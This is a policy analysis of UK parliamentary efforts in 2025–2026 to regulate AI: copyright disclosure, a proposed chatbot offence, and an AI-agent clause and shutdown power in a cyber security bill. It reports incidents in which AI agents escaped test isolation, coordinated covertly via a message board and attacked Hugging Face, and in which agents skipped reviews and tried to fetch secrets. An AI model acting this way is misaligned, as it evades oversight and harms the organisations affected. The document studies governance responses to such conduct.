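On 10 June, MPs insisted on rejecting the amendment but offered changes of their own. This made the position much harder to hold, because peers who refused again would have taken much of the blame if the bill had failed.

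Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a crossbencher and composer, took over from Kidron for the last round on 11 June. According to Westminster Brief, he told the House that neither he nor Kidron wanted to collapse the bill and that he would call a vote only if the government gave no meaningful response. Hogan Lovells (2025) reports that the two Houses agreed on the text that day.

Peers stopped because they were not willing to destroy the rest of the bill to get a draft bill on copyright. They still had the votes. Kidron's support had fallen from 287 to 221 in just over two weeks, but the government's had also slipped, from 118 to 116, which left her a majority of 105. Ministers probably guessed from the start that peers would not sacrifice the bill, and a government that is confident of this can ignore almost any majority in the Lords.

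### What the government conceded on copyright

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received royal assent on 19 June. It places no duty on AI companies to disclose what they train on, but it requires the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in developing AI. Under pressure from the Lords, ministers shortened the deadline for both from a year to nine months and promised a progress statement, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*.

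The government's four defeats in ping-pong therefore changed one deadline in the Act by three months and added a requirement for one statement. Matheson's *UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill Passes the Lords Despite AI Concerns* fairly describes the bill as passing without "any substantive provisions" on AI models' use of copyright material.

Government policy may have changed more than the law did. The report and the assessment were due by 18 March 2026. That month the government confirmed that it would not create a broad copyright exception for AI training, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Moves to Criminalize Unsafe AI Chatbots While Confirming Licensing-First Copyright Position* (2026). The source is a technology vendor's digest that dates a Lords vote a day late, so campaigners should check the government's own report before quoting the digest. If the digest is right, ministers abandoned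 the plan that had originally alarmed the creative industries.

It's hard to say how much of that was due to Kidron. Musicians, publishers and newspapers were campaigning outside Parliament at the same time, and the consultation gave them another way to object. The Lords did keep the dispute in the news for five weeks and set a deadline for the government's answer. As far as the public record shows, the disclosure rules have still not been introduced. Mondaq's review of British AI law in September 2026 mentions the copyright dispute but no new duty resulting from it.

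### The chatbot offence of March 2026

On 18 March 2026, the deadline for the copyright report, peers voted 203 to 148 for Kidron's amendment 422D to the Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produces material promoting terrorism, helps choose targets, threatens national security or encourages activity that threatens public safety.

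The amendment would also have made it a crime to supply a chatbot without first assessing it for these risks, or to release one without acting on any risk the company had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. The House also agreed to the other amendments in the set. According to Lord Clement-Jones, the set would have outlawed coercive design and made senior technology executives personally liable (speech on Parallel Parliament).

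The duty to assess a chatbot before release is close to what many AI safety campaigners want for the most powerful models. Kidron's version covered far more products but far fewer dangers.

The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson of Flint, objected that the offences would "criminalise individuals without requiring intent or knowledge", according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. This was a good objection because a company could have tested its chatbot carefully, fixed every fault it found and still committed the main offence when a determined user got the chatbot to suggest a target. Activity that "threatens public safety" is also a vague description for an offence that can carry a prison sentence.

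Hanson's other main objection was that the offences would apply only to companies based in the UK. This mattered because Kidron had named ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, which all come from American companies. But she could have fixed both faults by redrafting, and she told the House she was willing to do that with ministers over the following few weeks.

### The power that ministers wanted instead

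Ministers agreed the law had a gap. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers a chatbot if it works as a search engine or lets users share content with each other. It doesn't cover one that only answers from its own model, as Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in a letter to the Conservative front bench. The government's amendment gave the technology secretary a power to close the gap by regulations, which both Houses would have to approve. Hanson said the power had to be broad because AI is changing quickly and nobody can draw a lasting distinction between kinds of chatbot.

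Kidron complained that the amendment "creates powers but offers no promise of protection". It did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content, so it did not cover chatbots that manipulate children without breaking any law. Officials had told her they meant to narrow the wording later, and could not guarantee what the final rules would cover. She also objected to giving "one person in one department" the power to rewrite an act that Parliament had spent years debating.

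She also doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. By her account, the Online Safety Act had so far led to one fine, of £55,000, and the regulator had no duty to take up a parent's complaint. Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher who had sat on the committee that examines regulations, told peers that the quality of many of them was "lamentable" (Parallel Parliament).

Both sides had a point, since regulations can keep up with new products better than an act can, but only if a minister writes them. Later in the same sitting, peers also passed the government's power, by 83 to 64. Turnout had fallen to under 150, from about 350 in the vote on Kidron's offence.

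### How the chatbot offence failed

The Commons considered the bill on 14 April. The Lords had made 532 amendments, 27 of them against the government's wishes, according to the House of Commons Library (2026). The minister, Sarah Jones, asked MPs to reject Kidron's whole set. She said regulation was "more effective and proportionate" than criminal law for chatbots, would reach companies abroad, and could cover image generators and talking toys. In return, she offered a report to Parliament by the end of the year on progress towards the regulations, according to UK Parliament's record.

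She preferred regulation to criminal law for chatbots, but the same bill contained a government amendment that made it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools, which use AI to create fake nude pictures of real people. The difference is presumably that nudification tools have only one purpose, unlike chatbots, which have thousands. That range of uses will also be a problem for anyone who wants criminal penalties for the makers of general-purpose AI.

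Two days later Kidron asked peers to insist on her amendments. She had met ministers only the night before, after they had tabled their alternative, and she called the promised report "process, not action" (Parallel Parliament). Her supporters agreed not to speak so the House could vote sooner. She lost by 115 to 121, and the proposed offences were dropped.

The table compares this vote with the one in March, using UK Parliament's division lists.

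| Group | For the offence, 18 March | For insisting, 16 April |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 79 | 46 |
| Liberal Democrat | 46 | 37 |
| Crossbench | 45 | 23 |
| Bishops | 9 | 1 |
| Labour | 3 | 1 |
| Others | 21 | 7 |
| Total for | 203 | 115 |
| Total against | 148 | 121 |

Hardly anyone changed sides. Kidron lost in April because 88 fewer peers voted with her than in March, while the government's vote fell by only 27. Seven more votes would have given her a win. Viscount Colville of Culross and Lord Stevenson of Balmacara had both put their names to the amendments and voted for the offence in March, but neither voted in April. The Bishop of Oxford, who had spoken for the amendments, didn't vote either. All three may have had good reasons to be absent.

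Earlier that day, 225 peers, some of whom might have helped her, had voted to insist on amendment 11, the fly-tipping measure that a Conservative frontbencher was defending. When the House reached chatbots, many of them had gone home or chose not to vote. Some may have felt that the government had offered enough, or that one refusal from the Commons settled the matter.

### What became law on chatbots

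Two sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* deal with the subject. Section 248 lets the technology secretary amend the Online Safety Act through regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI services to commit serious listed offences. The regulations can apply to services based abroad, let Ofcom fine companies that break them, and exempt whole kinds of AI service.

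Section 249 requires a progress report by 31 December 2026, unless ministers have laid draft regulations before Parliament by then. The power has been in force since the bill received royal assent at the end of April, but it has no effect on children who use chatbots until ministers use it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2026) expected them to do so, and to act quickly on a consultation about children's online safety that closed in May.

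The power itself, the most valuable part of this, came before Kidron's victory on 18 March, which added only the progress report. Stevenson, a Labour peer, thanked Hanson in March for listening to the debates at committee stage and said the power was "as close as I have seen this Government move", though not far enough (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Cass contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26* (2026)). Ministers instead attributed the power to their work with Ofcom. Both explanations may be true.

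### How Kidron builds a majority

Kidron starts with sponsors from several parts of the House. Stevenson from Labour, Clement-Jones from the Liberal Democrats and Colville from the crossbenches put their names to the chatbot amendments, so peers could support the amendments without supporting a rival party.

She also arranges for peers to hear from people outside Parliament shortly before they vote. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, came to Parliament with her husband on 5 March. On 10 March, 31 organisations and individuals publicly backed the chatbot offence, according to MLex's *Criminalize unsafe AI chatbots, campaigners urge UK government* (2026). By the day of the vote, Kidron claimed the support of 45 expert organisations, which she believed had written to every peer.

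Her evidence was recent but uneven. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had reported the week before that eight in ten of the chatbots it tested would help to plan a shooting. That finding was relevant to the offence, and a minister could look it up. Kidron also read out a Reddit post in which a parent claimed that Amazon's Alexa+ had asked a small girl what she was wearing. The claim may well be true, but nobody in the chamber could check it, and a less respected speaker would have taken a risk by using it.

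She asks for something a doubtful peer can agree to. In March she invited the House to tell ministers, "If you can't accept this, come back with something". A peer who thought the offence badly drafted could vote for it on that basis, knowing that the Commons would look at it again. (This probably also makes support easier to lose in the second round, when ministers have come back with something.)

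None of this lobbying works without the support of a large party. On 2 March, Kidron proposed making companies assess the risk that their AI could generate images of child sexual abuse. She lost by 121 to 145, with only 11 Conservatives voting with her, according to UK Parliament. Sixteen days later, 79 Conservatives voted for the chatbot offence and two against, and Kidron understood that their party had given them a free vote. Without the extra 68 Conservatives, she would have lost again. Garcia's visit and the new evidence may have moved some of them, but the front bench's attitude probably mattered more.

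### Comparing the two campaigns

| | Copyright, 2025 | Chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main outside support | The creative industries, with some famous performers | Child safety and other expert groups, and bereaved parents |
| Conservative front bench | Backed Kidron's argument | Allowed a free vote |
| Liberal Democrats | In favour | In favour |
| The harm | Companies using identifiable works without paying | A child's suicide, and violence that chatbots had offered to help plan |
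| Largest majority in the Lords | 169 | 55 |
| Votes won after the Commons first said no | 3 | 0 |
| What reached the act | A report, an assessment and a progress statement | A power to make rules, and a progress report |

The amendment backed by the creative industries won a bigger majority than the one backed by child safety groups, although the second addressed a more shocking harm. The creative industries had a common interest, money and a simple request. According to Parallel Parliament, Viscount Camrose told the minister in June 2025 how strongly peers "on all sides of the House" felt. The child safety groups had a stronger moral case, but they proposed a new set of crimes, which a minister can find fault with much more easily than a duty to publish information.

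The chatbot amendment passed by the smaller majority but led to the stronger provision in law, most likely because ministers already wanted to regulate chatbots and disagreed with Kidron about how, whereas they had not decided what they wanted on copyright. Peers seem to have more success getting a government to act sooner than getting it to change its policy.

### What a campaign on loss of control shares with these two

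A campaign about losing control of AI has some of the same strengths. Its supporters come from every large party, and they can quote a manifesto promise of binding rules, which Kidron could not do for either of her amendments. Since the summer of 2026 they have also had real incidents to cite, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which is far more concrete than anything Lord Fairfax of Cameron could offer in January.

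But the victim of that attack was a technology company, and no parent can come to Parliament to talk about it. Copyright owners could point to their own books and songs, while the worst harm that AI risk campaigners fear has not happened, so a peer has to accept an argument about the future before voting with them.

The campaign also lacks the support of an industry like music or publishing, with its own lobbyists and a direct interest in winning. Its supporters agree less about the remedy, too. Every copyright owner could support disclosure, while peers who worry about superintelligence variously want a ban, compulsory testing or a commission. An amendment requiring companies to report serious incidents or show their test results would resemble Kidron's copyright request more than her chatbot offences, and would probably attract more votes.

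Ministers will probably answer with an argument about process. They told peers to wait for a consultation on copyright and for regulations on chatbots. On advanced AI, Andy Burnham has already said that international principles should come first. A campaign that carries an amendment should therefore expect to be offered a report, and decide in advance what would make one worth having, such as a fixed date, a named list of questions and a duty to publish draft rules.

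It should also be careful about assuming that Labour peers who support its cause will vote against the government. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, who has signed ControlAI's statement, voted with the government against the chatbot offence in both March and April. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who wants a moratorium on superintelligence, and Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, who later pressed ministers about testing, did so in March. They may have disliked the drafting, as Hanson did, but only three Labour peers voted for the offence.

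## The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 security rules for operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power networks, and extends them to large data centres and to companies that run other organisations' IT. Ministers didn't write it with runaway AI in mind, but in October 2026 the Lords added a clause on AI agents. This is the closest that AI risk campaigners have come to changing a government bill in the Lords, although the government wrote the clause and it does much less than the campaigners asked for.

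The rules rely heavily on reporting. An operator would have to notify its regulator of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, as the Labour MP Luke Myer explained on 16 June in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Twelve regulators share the work, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*, and they deal with risks such as equipment failure and human error as well as hacking. Damage that an AI agent did to a hospital's systems without an attacker's help would presumably be covered too.

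### Alex Sobel's shutdown power

Alex Sobel, who later introduced the separate bill to ban superintelligence, proposed an amendment to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI backed it. Some accounts date the amendment to March 2026 and others to May, and both could be right. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists amendment papers throughout March and April, then a new series from 15 May, the day after ministers reintroduced the bill in a new session. MPs would normally have had to table their amendments again then. May is the better date for the version MPs debated, which Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that month.

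By 3 June the amendment had 11 supporters besides Sobel: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Its text, in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), sets three conditions for an emergency. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a security or operational failure in a computer system covered by the bill, that an AI system running in a data centre helped to cause it, and that it poses a "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

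After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres used for AI would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. Every six months, the government would have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligent AI.

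The power was narrower than its supporters suggested. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI said the power would also help if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligent AI in the UK. But a company training such a system would not yet have damaged anyone's network, so the minister would have no emergency to act on. The system would also have to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services. A model still in private testing might well fall outside the power, even if it was dangerous.

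Sobel also told MPs that any operator given a shutdown order would have an immediate right to go to the High Court. The draft mentions that right only in connection with a further set of powers, which ministers could use against operators suspected of breaking the rules. An operator could probably challenge a shutdown order in court anyway, but a campaign should check an MP's speech against the draft before an opponent does.

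A more serious objection is that turning off a data centre could cause the kind of disruption the power was meant to prevent. Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". The minister could instead order the shutdown of a single AI system. This would usually be better, but it would only work if the operator could separate that system from everything else on the same machines.

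### What happened in the Commons

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June. Myer and Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, supported it, and Ward asked the minister how the government would otherwise get such powers. Sobel said he would not push it to a vote but hoped the minister would consider adding it to the bill. This was probably wise, because the government defeated another amendment that day, on reducing reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

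Computer Weekly had already reported that the government did not endorse the shutdown power. In the debate, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that any extension of the rules should be proportionate and based on a systematic assessment, though he was talking about food and other sectors. In July he wrote to MPs to answer questions left unanswered in the debate. UK Parliament lists the letter's subjects as the food sector, internet-connected components and the protections in the bill, so Ward may still not have an answer.

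A less dramatic proposal was closer to what the government eventually did. In February, written evidence to the Commons committee on the bill, published by UK Parliament, pointed out that the criteria for reporting an incident covered its length, its location and the number of users affected, but not whether AI was involved. A new kind of AI failure would therefore be recorded as an ordinary incident, and could recur elsewhere because nobody had noticed the pattern. The evidence proposed flagging reports of incidents involving AI and passing them to the AI Security Institute, which could warn other sectors.

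Amendment 6, which MPs debated alongside Sobel's, would have required much the same thing. It would have given the national team that handles cyber incidents 72 hours to send the institute technical details of any incident materially involving machine learning (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Ministers' own amendments that day were minor and technical, and none dealt with AI.

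### What peers proposed in September

The Lords gave the bill its second reading on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked it. Westminster Brief's excerpt from the minister's opening speech covers data centres, the electricity grid and IT contractors. Peers had far more to say about AI agents when committee stage began on 1 September. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

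Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres. He called the powers a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system "before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". Sobel's version could not have done that, because its powers applied only after a compromise had happened. If Clement-Jones kept Sobel's definition of an emergency, his amendment had the same flaw.

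Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that the power was necessary but would solve only half the problem, because Britain depends on foreign technology companies. Civo would gain business if Britain depended on them less, but Boost is right that the power would have limits, because ministers could use it to turn off data centres in Britain but not those in other countries.

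Lord Tarassenko, the AI researcher, tabled amendments 12, 85 and 86 on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* gives the Hugging Face attack as one of the reasons. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. An institute with legal powers could, in principle, demand an explanation from the company instead of asking for one. Tarassenko had already made his proposal in June, before the attack gave him a much better example.

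Lord Birt, a crossbencher and former director-general of the BBC, wanted a single regulator called the Office for Cyber Resilience. He thought 12 sectors left out too much of the economy, so the office could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules as threats emerged. Lord Holmes of Richmond supported him and recalled the AI Authority in his own private member's bill. The proposal has some merit for AI in particular, because if the same agent failed in the same way at a hospital, a water company and an airport, three regulators might each treat the failure as an isolated incident. The government rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq.

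Peers considered the bill in Grand Committee, so none of these amendments could have passed in September against the government's wishes. Their supporters had to wait for report stage on 26 October, when they would have needed Conservative votes to win. UK Parliament's division lists for that day would show whether a shutdown power came close to passing.

### The government's own clause

On 12 October the government announced it would "explore" strengthening the bill to protect essential services from AI. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. The government would also look at how to identify and report near misses, so that people could learn from them before anyone was hurt. It promised to work out the details with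 Parliament, technical experts and operators.

Ministers tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Peers reportedly agreed to it at report stage on 26 October, and the bill had its third reading on 2 November.

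The clause applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller explains in *Cyber security* that the government can then gather information about the incident. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes powers that go much further. By her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make developers test their own models, and penalise those that refused.

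Both descriptions could be accurate if the clause applies in few situations but gives ministers wide powers when it does. Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to manage its network, and the agent shuts down part of the network without permission. The company would already have to report the incident to its regulator. Under the clause, the government could ask how the company had lost control of the agent. Smith's broader powers would matter if the fault seemed to lie in the underlying model, because officials might then want to question the American developer and see its test results.

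The bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier", a company whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. Smith thinks this could happen if an energy company or data centre used the developer's model, or a system built on one of its openly published models. The bill lets regulators decide which suppliers are critical, so a developer would not automatically be covered if a customer in an essential sector used its model.

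Much of the rest depends on regulations that ministers will write after consulting the industry. Campaigners will want to see how quickly a company must answer, whether the AI Security Institute receives the answers, and what happens to a foreign company that ignores the request. Baroness Kidron's chatbot campaign ended with a similar power to make rules later.

Neither Miller nor Smith describes a power to switch an AI system off. On 20 August, the National Cyber Security Centre had advised organisations to limit their agents' access and retain the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). The government's own experts therefore thought an off switch was useful, but one controlled by the organisation using the agent. That makes sense for everyday failures, because the organisation will probably notice them first. It is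 less reassuring if the organisation doesn't want to use the switch, which was the case Sobel and Clement-Jones had in mind.

### Critics who want more

Jack Miller of the technology company HelmGuard thinks the clause is too weak. He objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had", so a business that never watched its agents might escape the rule. This is not entirely convincing, because the clause refers to a loss of oversight *or control*, and a company whose agent wrecks a network has surely lost control of the agent, whether or not anyone was watching.

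Miller's complaint about near misses is stronger. When HelmGuard began to monitor its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in outside software without approval. One tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems, but HelmGuard's defences stopped it. All of this was buried 50 to 100 steps into a task. Miller argues that the bill would not require a company to report any of it, because the attempt to fetch secrets did no harm and reporting near misses is voluntary.

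The government had mentioned near misses on 12 October, so it evidently saw their value. Air accident investigators have long learned from them. A campaign that wants early warning of AI escaping control should care more about compulsory near-miss reports than about powers that apply after a disaster. It could press for these reports when ministers consult on the regulations.

### Critics who want less

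Elle Smith accepts that the government has a role in managing AI risks, but thinks the clause is too broad. She worries mainly that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer and depends on American and Chinese models, including for defence against cyberattacks. Extra rules might make companies slower to offer their best models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union.

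Those figures show that delays already happen, but they predate the clause, so they can't show how much difference it would make. A power that applies only after an incident should worry a developer less than one requiring approval before every release. But Smith's concern would be much more reasonable if ministers used the power to demand tests from any company whose model reached a British power station.

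She also complains about the lack of time for scrutiny, and this complaint is better supported. Peers had one week between the clause's appearance and report stage. MPs had finished with the bill in June. The two Lords committees that examine ministers' powers and constitutional questions had published their reports on the bill in July, three months before the clause existed. The chair of the Constitution Committee, Lord Strathclyde, exchanged letters about the bill with the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, between 20 and 30 October, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The letters' titles do not refer to AI.

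Campaigners should be uneasy about the method that produced the clause so quickly, even if they are pleased with the clause itself, because a government could also use that method to weaken safety rules.

### The Commons debate in November

Because the Lords had changed the bill, it had to go back to the Commons, where MPs debated it in late November. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, said AI was "putting a booster rocket" under the threat from criminals and hostile states. She asked the minister for an example of what the AI clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her, Miller reports.

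That was a poor answer, since the attack on Hugging Face was the obvious example. Perhaps the minister wasn't sure it would count. Hugging Face is an American company that shares AI models and may not supply anything the bill treats as essential. The agents belonged to another American company. If the clause doesn't cover the incident that probably prompted it, ministers ought to be able to say so.

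Miller, writing after the debate, still described the clause as part of the bill, so MPs presumably left it in. They had little reason to remove it, because it was the government's own. The bill does not appear to have received royal assent by 2 December. Even once it does, the AI powers will depend on the regulations.

### What made the government act

Campaigners proposed emergency powers over AI in the spring, peers took up the cause in September, and the government added an AI clause in October. This timing is consistent with the campaign having led to the clause, but it fits other explanations just as well.

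| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Written evidence asks for AI incidents to be flagged and shared |
| 16 June | MPs debate Sobel's shutdown power and the sharing of AI incident data |
| July | AI agents attack Hugging Face; Andy Burnham becomes prime minister |
| 20 August | The National Cyber Security Centre issues guidance on AI agents |
| 25 August | The government publishes an extra memorandum on the bill's powers |
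| 1 and 3 September | Peers debate the bill in Grand Committee |
| 12 October | The government announces that it will explore stronger protections |
| 19 October | Ministers table the AI clause |
| 26 October | Peers reportedly agree to it |

Between June and October, the agents attacked, the prime minister changed, the department responsible for the bill closed, and the bill moved to the House of Lords, where the government has no majority. Any of these could have made ministers more willing to add an AI clause, but they happened too close together to tell which did.

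The summer's incidents best explain the clause's contents. The clause deals with agents that people have lost control of, as happened in those incidents, and is designed to find out what went wrong. Miller says the Hugging Face attack is "widely seen" as the reason for the clause. Officials were also responding to the incidents before peers reached committee stage. The news site DIGIT links the August guidance to several recent cases of AI systems doing things nobody had authorised.

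Ministers had also been offered, in February and June, a way to learn from AI incidents, but they took no visible action. A sensible proposal and some parliamentary support were evidently not enough to make them act before the attack.

The timing of the clause is part of the case that peers influenced it. It appeared between the committee and report stages, when ministers usually make concessions, and after several peers had tried to add AI rules. None of those peers got what they had asked for, but they may still have had influence, because ministers often offer something weaker to avoid a defeat.

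But a government normally makes concessions only when it risks losing a vote. The Liberal Democrats had far too few peers to beat Labour alone. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative former AI minister, had spoken in favour of off switches, so his party might have supported a shutdown power. If the Conservatives had told the government's whips that they would support one, ministers had a good reason to offer a substitute.

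Burnham's arrival may explain why ministers were willing to rewrite the bill, but it explains less about AI, which was not among his main interests when he took office. After the old technology department closed, the bill's new department proposed 64 government amendments, according to Mondaq. Lord Holmes said they included new controls on high-risk suppliers. The memorandum of 25 August suggests that ministers were adding powers before peers had debated any AI amendments in committee. But officials may have started this work under Keir Starmer and found their new ministers more receptive.

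These explanations overlap. The incidents strengthened Clement-Jones and Tarassenko's case, and ministers could respond through legislation because a suitable bill was in the Lords at the time. Without a bill, they might have issued only guidance.

Events in the United States are a useful comparison. Lawmakers there put forward an "AI Kill Switch Act" and similar proposals after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, ITPro reports. British peers had nothing to do with that, which suggests that the incidents were enough to get politicians to propose legislation. (ControlAI briefs lawmakers in the United States as well, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

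The same bill seems to offer a clearer case of parliamentary influence. In June Sir Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, tried to stop British authorities from sharing cyber information with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial. Telecompaper reports that in October the government promised to limit such sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This addressed his concern directly, and no dramatic incident over the summer seems to explain it. The AI clause matches what Sobel or Clement-Jones wanted much less closely.

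On this evidence, the incidents were probably the main reason the government wanted a clause on AI agents, and the bill's stage in the Lords largely determined when the clause appeared. Peers may have sped it up or strengthened it. ControlAI can fairly say it had MPs discussing emergency powers over AI before the attack on Hugging Face, but there is no good evidence that the bill would lack the clause without ControlAI.

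### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be the date officials first asked for the clause to be drafted. A request in July or August would suggest that the incidents prompted it, since peers had not yet debated their amendments. A request in the second week of September would make the committee debates look much more important. The finished clause came only seven days after the promise to "explore" changes, so drafting almost certainly began before the announcement. A freedom of information request might produce the date, although departments can often withhold advice to ministers.

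The minister's speech on 26 October is easier to check. If Lloyd thanked particular peers for raising the issue and described meetings with them, that would be some evidence of their influence. If she spoke mainly about Hugging Face and the National Cyber Security Centre, that would be some evidence against it. Neither would be conclusive, because ministers often thank peers out of politeness and like to present their decisions as responses to events.

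The peers involved may know more. Clement-Jones and Tarassenko could say whether ministers showed them a draft, asked them to withdraw their amendments or changed the wording at their request. The Conservative front bench could say how it had planned to vote on a shutdown power. A campaign that wants to learn from the case should ask them soon, while they still remember the order of events, and before telling its donors that it changed the law.
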